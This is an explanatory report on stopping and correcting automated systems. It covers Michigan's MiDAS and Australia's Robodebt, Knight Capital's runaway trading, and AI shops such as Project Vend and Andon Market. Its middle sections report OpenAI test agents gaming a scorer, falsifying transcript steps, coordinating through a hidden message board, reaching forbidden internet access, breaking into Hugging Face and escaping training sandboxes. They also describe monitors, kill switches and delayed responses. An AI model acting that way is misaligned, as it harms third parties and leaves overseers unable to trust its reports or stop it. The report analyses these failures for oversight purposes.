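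The agency's records also make it hard to tell which cases belong in which group. The agency's witness said that an examiner had made the fraud findings against Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff. But the system's log recorded them as the output of an automatic batch process, which had moved her cases through several stages within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. If the agency counted many such cases as handled by staff, the real gap was wider than the figures show.

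A reversal did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency says that in most reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. The reversal figures therefore measure how often accusations of fraud failed, not how often the agency had overpaid. The review also excluded 4,955 cases that had already gone through appeals.

The 44% is still very high for decisions that involved people, and the interim count helps to explain it. In 72% of the reversals among these cases, the original finding was based on wages averaged over a quarter, a practice that the U.S. Department of Labor later disallowed. Excluding those cases from the count lowers the interim reversal rate from 47.5% to about 20%. Staff had to apply the same decision rules as the computer, so involving them could not correct a fault in the rules.

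### The bad rule and the missing staff

There are reasons not to blame automation alone. Averaging income is the same mistake whether a caseworker or a computer does it, and managers in both governments chose to keep the method after people told them it was wrong.

But the bad rule affected many more cases once the agencies removed the staff. Australian officers had sometimes used averaging before Robodebt, generally when they could not get better evidence. CSG likewise recommended it to Michigan for cases where the employer did not respond and the claimant gave no credible account. Averaging was defensible, if at all, as a last resort after somebody had looked for the facts, but it became the ordinary procedure once nobody did. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the agencies had let E, their chance of knowing the facts of a case, fall close to zero, and left the claimants to investigate.

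Both agencies also treated a failure to reply as evidence against the claimant. Claimants might not reply because they were guilty, or because they had moved house or closed an email account and never saw the message. A caseworker who sees a returned envelope can tell that the letter never arrived. Between 2014 and 2016, several of the Michigan agency's letters to Mendyk came back undelivered while it was taking her tax refunds and part of her wages.

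### Who could have corrected the systems

Claimants in both places complained about the errors, and in Michigan the remaining staff did too. According to a 2021 opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy unit, said he had unsuccessfully advised against the fraud decision rules. Staff later told the director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had the automatic findings switched off in August 2015. By then the agency also faced a federal lawsuit, so it is hard to say how much the staff's warning achieved by itself. MiDAS had been making findings for 22 months, compared with more than four years for Robodebt.

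Anyone who compared a payslip with the average could see the fault, and Australian officials had legal advice about it before they began. The employees whom claimants could reach were less able to deal with it. Debra Singleton, who ran benefit collections in Michigan, testified that her unit told callers with questions about a fraud finding to hang up and ring another number, because the agency did not allow transfers between its helplines. She also had no power to stop collection.

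People higher up had the formal authority to change both systems. Both governments controlled the rules that caused the harm, unlike the Post Office, which depended on Fujitsu to run and explain Horizon. FAST Enterprises wrote the code for MiDAS, but the agency alone set the fraud rules. Moffett-Massey could approve any change to the system, and Australian ministers could have ended averaging with an instruction. They kept defending the methods. In September 2015, a month after the switch-off, Moffett-Massey told the Department of Labor that her staff had found nothing in the federal rules that forbade automatic fraud findings.

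Michigan easily stopped new findings by turning off that one function and keeping the rest of MiDAS running, but dealing with the old findings took much longer. The agency kept taking money from Mendyk's wages and tax refunds until July 2016. In January 2017 it went to court to stop Cahoo's bankruptcy from cancelling her debt, and about a month later it issued a new decision in her case.

Working without automatic findings required trained staff, and Michigan had let a third of its workforce go. The agency took until August 2017 to review 62,784 old cases. It already had a backlog before the switch-off. Government Technology cites a September 2014 report in which CSG found that older cases took up 33% of the workload and expected the backlog to continue. Australia had an easier fallback, because it could return to asking for payslips and pursue fewer people.

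### What the governments changed

Michigan's first changes addressed the main faults. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes an agreement under which trained staff review every potential fraud case and the agency sends its findings by post as well as by email. The agency also asks employers for weekly wages and delays collection while an appeal is pending. A later state law forbids fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies. The agency refunded about $20.8 million. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that the state's fund for penalty money had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, which suggests that the agency had at least some financial reason not to check its fraud findings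 closely.

Claimants had mixed results in court. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court allowed Bauserman and others to seek damages from the state for violating its constitution, and the state then settled their case for $20 million. In 2023 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit ruled in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* that Geskey and Moffett-Massey were immune from the remaining claims. It reasoned that these plaintiffs had received notices and could have used several levels of appeal before the state took any money, so no earlier case clearly made the procedure unlawful. Appeal rights can therefore protect officials from liability even when few claimants manage to use them.

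It is less clear whether people now make the decisions in practice. In 2016 John Philo of the Sugar Law Center, which represented claimants, told Michigan Public that the state was still deciding fraud cases automatically, although the state said that a person reviewed every one. According to Bridge Michigan, MiDAS flagged 540,000 of 1.7 million claims during the pandemic, and payments on them stopped. The ban on automatic findings does not prevent this, because the agency can withhold a payment without finding anyone guilty. Michigan Capitol Confidential, the news service of a think tank, reports that about 800,000 fraud investigations were open in December 2022 and that the agency had made no payment in nearly 80% of them. Claimants faced long waits instead of false accusations because the state required human review without hiring enough reviewers.

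Bridge Michigan reports that the agency awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS. The agency's director hoped to have the new system working by 2025, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). In 2026 Michigan began introducing AI into decisions on food aid to reduce errors.

The clearest change in Australia has been the ban on debts based only on averages. The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, including one for a body with the power to monitor automated decisions, according to The Standard's *Dozens of findings after inquiry into robodebt scheme*. The government accepted nearly all of them, at least in principle, in November 2023. But in 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported that the government had unlawfully cancelled the benefits of nearly 1,000 jobseekers between 2022 and 2024. Parliament had given officials discretion over such cancellations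 in 2022, but the department responsible had not changed its automated process to let them use it.

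## Stopping systems that are already acting at Knight Capital and OpenAI

The harm from Robodebt and MiDAS built up slowly, one letter at a time, so even a late decision to stop spared many people. Other systems can do most of their damage before managers can meet. In August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes of faulty automated trading. In July 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into another company's systems over three days, and OpenAI took a further week to learn that the agents were its own. Unlike the agencies that defended income averaging, neither company wanted what its system was doing. The problem was how long they took to notice the harm, find its source and halt the system.

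### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates stockbrokers, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) reconstructs how the program failed. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

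In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the eight servers that ran SMARS, so that customers could take part in a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician missed the eighth server, and nobody checked the work. The new code was meant to replace a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. Knight had reused the setting that once switched Power Peg on, so any order for the new programme that reached the eighth server would start Power Peg. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked.

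The first warnings came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August. Before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to SMARS and contained the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them, so they missed almost an hour and a half in which they could have fixed the fault at no cost.

When trading began, the eighth server kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already bought or sold. SMARS generated more than four million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account collected positions from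 several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS when it malfunctioned, so the technology team looked for the fault while the program kept trading. At one point the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, and Power Peg then started on those servers too.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions, or about $10 million for each minute of faulty trading. The positions had grown by almost $2.5 million a second on average, so an automatic stop tied to the account's $2 million limit would have acted almost at once.

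Knight's staff could have ended the losses without understanding the fault by disconnecting SMARS from the market. SMARS carried at least 1% of US share trading, so customers would have had to wait or go elsewhere, but that disruption was small compared with losing $10 million a minute. Knight had given its staff no guidance on when to disconnect the system. It had also missed an earlier chance to consider this. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk used test data by mistake, and it responded with measures against that particular error.

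### Limits, kill switches and circuit breakers

A US regulation, the market access rule, already required much of what Knight lacked. Since 2011, brokers with direct access to exchanges have had to stop orders from reaching the market if they are plainly wrong, appear to be duplicates or would take the firm past a preset limit. The chief executive must certify each year that these controls comply with the rule.

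Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule. They had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself went wrong. The chief executive then signed a certificate stating only that Knight had "processes" to comply. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

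A pre-trade limit of this kind works even if nobody is watching, while a kill switch usually depends on a person deciding to use it, although a firm can set it to act automatically. Exchanges offer brokers switches that cancel all of a firm's open orders and block new ones. European Union rules require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. A kill switch would have suited Knight well because it works whichever program or server is at fault. But it does not undo completed trades, so Knight would still have had to sell whatever it had already bought.

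Circuit breakers stop trading for everyone. US exchanges normally halt all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. These halts protect the market from panic. Knight's orders would not have triggered them, because they pushed some shares up and others down. Exchanges also pause trading in a single stock after a sharp move. Knight's orders helped to move 37 stocks by more than 10%, but pausing those would have left Knight free to keep trading the others.

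These tools work because share orders pass through a few exchanges that can refuse them. An AI agent with internet access can act on thousands of organisations' systems without going through a comparable intermediary. Either its developer has to build equivalent controls or those organisations have to defend themselves.

### How OpenAI traced an attack to its own agents

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents in a closed environment, with some of its usual safeguards switched off, and asked each agent to exploit a flaw in a piece of software. In its August technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. Many agents looked for ways to cheat instead.

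METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They seem to have been mainly trying to learn how the tests' automatic scorer worked.

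| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to the hacking tests, but on-call staff advise that the tests need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken control of an internal service, and start to rebuild it |
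| 7 July | The hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |

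OpenAI's staff saw several signs of trouble before the attack. By 27 June they had traced the activity to the right tests and could have stopped them. On 5 July they found a serious intrusion by their own agents but treated it as a software weakness. They closed the routes the agents had used, told the software's maker and restarted the tests within two days. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know of the message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen an agent use it about six weeks earlier. Like Knight after its loss in 2011, OpenAI fixed the particular fault but left the larger problem in place. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed or failed to act on these warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

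OpenAI did not stop the attack. METR found that activity peaked on 11 July and that many of the agents' runs ended early the next day, for reasons it could not establish. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, according to Dubach, a blogger who relays the company's timeline. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous AI agent was responsible but not whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

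The alert on 19 July concerned new activity inside OpenAI's systems, which at first seemed unrelated. While investigating it, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and that its investigation had also found OpenAI's systems. Neither company could identify the attacker until they compared records.

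Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37 UTC on 19 July, more than five and a half hours after the alert at 12:03. During those hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down all work involving this family of models, but it later found another version running and shut it down on 29 July.

The agents' records were not fully reliable either. Many agents looked for ways to alter their own transcripts because they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had reached an answer. METR found falsified steps, all on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors use, and that it found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. Even so, an agent that aims only for a passing score may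 have a reason to hide what it did, so managers cannot assume that today's agents have no hidden agendas.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and did not examine how the company had detected or handled the incident, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. The company is credible about the failures it admits, since they embarrass it, but there may have been others.

### Incidents that came to light later

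OpenAI's agents had also accessed an Australian Medicare portal in June. OpenAI learned of this about two months later, in August, and told the Australian government on 10 September, between ten days and six weeks after learning of it. OpenAI may have spent some of that second delay checking the facts, but weak monitoring does not explain it, because OpenAI already knew that something had happened. It had told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection.

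*Создан «стоп-кран» для ChatGPT на случай его выхода из-под контроля* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site CNews, reports that OpenAI agents took over a German website for programmers in the spring and used it as a forum. The public did not hear of it until September.

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that some agents found keys for accessing Department of Education data, and others reposted public information from the SEC elsewhere online. The incidents did not appear to have exposed anything confidential. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack the Department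 of Education's site, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The notices resulted from a review that began after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, OpenAI might have found many of the other incidents much later or not at all.

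### The pauses and restarts

After the July incident, OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code. For two weeks it also halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the newest models it intended to release. Fortune (2026) reported both measures on 18 August. Smaller runs then resumed, but OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards (Campus Technology, *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). Many other tasks had to wait until OpenAI had moved them to more secure environments (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*). OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026) and began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September.

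The next pause came within weeks. On 20 September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access during training, and contacted an outside chatbot. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI says that a second model, which monitors training, detected this. The company contained the incident, although the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) says that its kill switch failed.

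Accounts differ on when this pause began. Condon says OpenAI decided to pause a few hours after the 25 September disclosure about government websites. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI says it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which implies a start on 20 September. If that is right, OpenAI paused before the public knew of either problem.

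OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes how the company used the pause to cut its training environments off from the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents look for ways out. The agents escaped from some of the environments and reached the live internet, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they found before it restarted training. It did not announce the restart until 23 October.

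OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters in late September. OpenAI later described this as a delay to give it more time to meet its safety criteria, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

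### Where the time went

| | Knight Capital | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| First missed warning before the harm | 89 minutes | About 46 days |
| Start of the harm until staff noticed | Almost none | 8 days until the alert, 9 until the link to Hugging Face |
| Noticing until the system stopped | About 45 minutes | 5.5 hours until shutdown began; 6 days until all work on the main model stopped |
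| Who ended the harm | Knight | Hugging Face, before OpenAI noticed |

The harm at OpenAI was slower than at Knight, and investigating across two companies takes longer than checking a trading account, but the figures still show that the companies had different weaknesses. Knight's staff noticed the problem when the market opened but did not understand it, and they had no instructions for stopping the system without understanding the problem. OpenAI's staff lost most of their time before they knew there was an attack.

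OpenAI's main technical response was a stopping system called Control Room, announced in November. The software that runs a research model needs permission from Control Room before it processes a request. Once someone stops a task, Control Room blocks further requests for it, and the model halts within 35 seconds. The delay occurs because the software stores permissions briefly to cope with heavy traffic, and OpenAI says it is trying to remove the delay. The Insider reports that if Control Room fails, all requests stop until it works again. This protection already covers research on the most advanced models, and OpenAI said it would soon extend it to the rest. The company also checks for models running outside the system, which addresses the problem of the version it missed in July.

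The technology site The Register, cited by CNews, asked how much damage a rogue agent could do in 35 seconds. At Knight's average rate, it would have made about 52,000 trades and lost about $6 million in that time, which is serious but only a little over 1% of Knight's total loss. For OpenAI, the delay before the decision to stop matters much more. The company was unaware of the attack for eight days, and Control Room, had it existed in July, would have shortened only the last few hours of the episode.

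OpenAI's new targets for responding to alerts may therefore be a more important change, though a less conspicuous one. The company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring picks up a concern. For the most serious alerts, it expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, on-call staff let the tests continue because they saw no need to stop them, but under the new rule they would need a reason to let the work continue. Staff now have to presume that the alarm is right, whereas courts in the Horizon cases presumed that the computer was right. If staff meet both targets, a dangerous task should stop about an hour after the monitoring picks it up. That would have been too slow for Knight but much faster than OpenAI's response in July.

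The rule depends on the monitoring working. OpenAI claims its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but the company made this judgement after learning what to look for. The Straits Times reports that a review by METR and Redwood Research earlier in 2026 found several new weaknesses, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the weaknesses affecting the safeguards on its products, but they had not verified the fixes.

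OpenAI could also stop its systems with less disruption to its business than Knight could. Knight could have halted SMARS only by interrupting customers' orders. OpenAI paused training and internal research, so it could keep selling its existing products. Pauses will be more disruptive if AI agents come to do a larger share of the company's research.

### Slow to notice, willing to stop

There is good reason to call OpenAI's conduct a failure of control. The company ran agents with strong hacking abilities, let tests continue after an alert and restarted them after a serious intrusion. It learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only after Hugging Face had stopped the attack and published an account of it. Some other organisations waited months to hear what OpenAI's agents had done to them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, OpenAI always had the formal authority to stop its agents, but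 it knew too little about them to use that authority.

The same record also shows OpenAI stopping work it valued. The company wrote in August that its security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It held back its largest training run, paused again in September and shelved a flagship model while its rivals continued. The Post Office and the Australian government, which had no competitors who might gain from a pause, had spent years defending their systems. OpenAI also published unflattering details and allowed outside investigators to read more than a thousand transcripts.

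OpenAI's willingness to stop is real, but it has limits. It first paused under heavy pressure from lawmakers and the press, and in September it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI decided for itself when it had met that condition, even though every further day of delay hurt the company. It paused again when its own monitoring found a new problem, which suggests that the first pause was more than a response to bad publicity.

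Outside assessors may eventually make such decisions easier to check. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, which will examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they will get less access than chief executive Sam Altman promised in September, when he agreed to match a rival's offer of employee-level access. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The assessors can tell the public what they find, but the agreements as described do not let them stop a training run.

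Exame cites an Axios report of 24 November in which employees of OpenAI and Anthropic describe unreleased models that are more capable and harder to control. One option under discussion is to keep future models inside the laboratories. That would protect customers, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

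## Shops and cafés run by AI managers

Some companies have put AI agents in charge of real businesses, with money, customers and in some cases human staff. The best-documented trials involve Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up founded in 2023 that tests how AI agents handle real work. The businesses are tiny and their owners can step in at any time, so correcting the AI manager should be easy.

### Project Vend

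In June 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, said it had let a version of Claude run a small shop in the lunchroom of its San Francisco office. The agent, named Claudius, sold snacks and novelties to staff, while Andon Labs built the equipment and software and kept the shelves stocked. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the first attempt lost money. Staff talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes far below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

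For a second phase, Anthropic switched to newer Claude models and gave Claudius better tools. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, compare suppliers in a web browser and collect a customer's money before placing an order. Anthropic gave it no way to pay, so it had to ask a human before each purchase. It could still offer discounts and make promises to customers without human approval.

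Claudius got a second vending machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and loss-making weeks became rare. But it was still easy to trick. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the system in their newsroom, they manipulated it into giving away its whole stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

### A supervisor built on the same model

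Anthropic also gave Claudius a boss, a second agent called Seymour Cash with the title of chief executive. Cash set sales targets and told Claudius that all financial decisions needed Cash's approval. Anthropic wanted to put more pressure on Claudius to perform and to stop it from giving away so much.

After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. Cash approved nearly nine in ten of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, and refused more than a hundred. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item rather than part of it, as a discount does. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money in spite of Cash, its chief executive. Cash may have contributed little even to the fall in discounts, because Anthropic was improving Claudius's instructions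 over the same period and staff were getting tired of haggling.

Anthropic attributes Cash's weakness to both agents running on the same underlying model. A second check is useful only if it catches mistakes that the first one misses. Suppose customers propose 100 bad deals and Claudius accepts 20. If a supervisor also accepts a fifth of bad deals, but its mistakes are unrelated to Claudius's, only about four deals will get past both. If it falls for the same arguments as Claudius, all 20 will. Testing the supervisor alone would not reveal the problem, because it would accept a fifth of bad deals in both cases.

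An engineer once asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash called the idea brilliant, and the two agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. Cash cancelled the plan at once. Neither agent had checked before that whether the contract was legal.

An AI supervisor has time to read every request, so it seems to avoid the overload that Aghion and Tirole describe in managers. But it needs more than the request itself to judge whether granting it is a good decision. Cash had no better information than Claudius and had been trained in the same way. Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' bad decisions came from their training to be helpful, which led them to treat customers as a friend would. A supervisor based on another company's model might have different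 weaknesses, but Project Vend did not test one.

The agents could also encourage each other. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that Claudius and Cash had spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". HurumoAI, a start-up whose executives and employees were all AI agents, had a related problem. Briefly's *All of My Employees Are AI Agents, and So Are My Executives* quotes the start-up's co-founder, the only human there, on an unexpected telephone call from Ash, the agent he had made chief technology officer. The call suggested that his agents were talking without his knowledge and deciding on work he had not ordered. They broke no rule, because he had allowed them to communicate freely. This is one founder's anecdote, but it shows how someone who owns a company and has full authority to direct it can still learn of its plans from a subordinate.

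### Why procedures worked better

Anthropic had more success with a written procedure. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer a request for a new product with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, Anthropic instructed it to look up both before replying. Customers then faced higher prices and longer waits, but the offers were realistic. Anthropic writes that it had "rediscovered that bureaucracy matters", because checklists preserve what an organisation has learned from earlier mistakes.

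The procedure brought in information from outside the conversation, such as a supplier's actual price, before Claudius made a decision. Cash, by contrast, usually judged a request after Claudius had framed it. The model also does not need to notice that a customer is misleading it, because it does the same lookup for every request. Anthropic introduced the procedure and better research tools at the same time, so it cannot say how much each contributed.

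Dividing the work helped too. A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom clothing and other merchandise, while Claudius concentrated on food and drink. Much of the merchandise sold at a decent profit. Anthropic believes adding Clothius worked better than adding the chief executive, partly because Clothius and Claudius had clearly separate jobs.

### Who may give an AI manager orders

Before Cash became chief executive, Anthropic's staff voted on its name. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague told Claudius, without offering evidence, that their entire part of the company had voted for this, then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir". Claudius mistook this for a vote on who should be chief executive and announced that Mihir had been elected. The people overseeing the project had to take back control and install Cash as planned.

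A correction was enough to undo Claudius's mistake because its announcement had not changed who ran the project. If Claudius had been able to hand out passwords or bank account access, the mistake might have given Mihir real powers, and undoing it would have taken more. An organisation can limit this risk by not letting the agent control who has access.

An agent is easy to hijack if it believes anyone who claims authority, so a well-designed one has to refuse some requests to give up control. A refusal is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose a magazine employee with no role in a business asks its AI manager to hand over to a human, and the agent declines. It might be resisting correction, or it might be ignoring an outsider, as a human manager should. To test whether the agent accepts correction, someone it has been told to obey has to give the order, and the agent has to be able to confirm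 who is asking. Even if the agent complies, its owner still needs a way to cut off its access without its cooperation, because it might not comply next time.

### Andon Market and Andon Café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened two businesses in which AI agents manage human employees. One is Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude, $100,000, a payment card and the goal of making a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the prices, hired decorators and interviewed applicants by telephone. It hired two shop assistants, who earn $22 to $24 an hour without health insurance, according to Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article based on New York Times reporting.

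The shop lost about $13,000 in its first weeks. Luna estimated that the shop needed to take about $500 a day, or roughly $15,000 a month, to break even, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which cites Bloomberg. Half of that would go on rent. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders correctly considered unlikely. By September, screens in the shop showed $60,000 left of the original $100,000. A reporter from the local news site SFGate, quoted on Slashdot, found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon and wrote that sales lagged far behind the cost of running the AI.

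Andon Café in Stockholm started with a budget of just over $21,000 and an agent called Mona, which ran on Google's Gemini model. Mona arranged the electricity and internet contracts, obtained food-handling and outdoor-seating permits, and advertised for baristas. In less than a month the café sold more than $5,700 worth of food and drink, but had under $5,000 of its budget left, according to *Human Barista, AI Boss*, an Associated Press report carried by Republic World. Much of the money had gone on one-off setup costs. The café has not recovered. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reports fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days the fees for running the model equal or exceed the takings.

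Both agents made strange purchases. Luna ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the surplus on sale. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona buying 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas said they could not cook the eggs, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. Mona also bought 22.5 kilograms of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas displayed such purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

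Other mistakes disrupted daily operations. Luna lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in. Scheduling errors later closed the shop for several days. Mona sometimes ordered too much bread and sometimes ordered it too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs suggested to the Associated Press that the cause was Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a language model can take into account at once. Once an old order dropped out of that window, Mona could no longer take it into account and might order the same thing again.

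This explanation fits the pattern of successes and failures. Applying for a permit is a single task with a form to fill in and an official who will reject a bad application. Much of a manager's work is more like ordering bread, which requires remembering last week's sales and this week's deliveries, and which nobody outside the business checks.

### How an AI manager came to dismiss a worker

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had decided to fire an employee. The company believed this was the first time an AI boss had done so.

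1. Luna wrote a staff handbook shortly before hiring began. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal warning, and further ones to dismissal, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising an article in The Decoder.
2. Luna lost track of the handbook. The worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts and once opened the shop 68 minutes late. Luna recorded only six of the 17. It gave the worker warnings and arranged extra training, but it did not apply the handbook's penalties.
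3. Staff at Andon Labs intervened. They asked Luna to search its memory for its own rules and to consider whether the worker was still a good fit, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*.
4. Luna first recommended a formal warning. A member of staff told it that the worker had already received warnings, and after further prompting Luna recommended dismissal, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*.
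5. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

Headlines about an AI firing a human therefore overstate Luna's part. People raised the question, supplied a missing fact, kept prompting after Luna had given a milder answer, and made the final decision. Andon Labs had the formal authority and better information than Luna. It openly acknowledged its role in its announcement, describing the dismissal as "admittedly one where we had to remind her to act" (quoted in The Star's *A real-life Terminator*, 2026).

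Managers at a less open employer could misuse the same procedure by repeatedly prompting the software until it recommends dismissing someone they want to get rid of, then presenting the recommendation as impartial. There is no sign that Andon Labs did this, and the worker's record included other reasons to act, such as snacks charged to the shop's card. Reviewers would need the prompts and earlier answers, as well as the final recommendation, to detect such pressure.

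Luna's lapse may have been unfair to the worker as well. Someone whose boss lets 11 late arrivals pass without recording them could reasonably conclude that the rule no longer applies. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told reporters that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner. He took this as evidence that an AI manager need not be harsher than a human one. That is fair, but an AI that is lenient because it has lost track of the rules could become strict as soon as someone reminds it of them. Laws on dismissal, covered in the next section, generally assume that an employer knows its own policy.

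Reports disagree on which model Luna ran on. The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6, as Spider's Web did in May, while TechFeed names the newer Claude Opus 4.8. Petersson told KTVU in April that the company would change models as better ones came out, so Luna may have run on both at different times. Because it is unclear which model recommended the dismissal, the case is weak evidence about any particular one.

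### Supervision at scale

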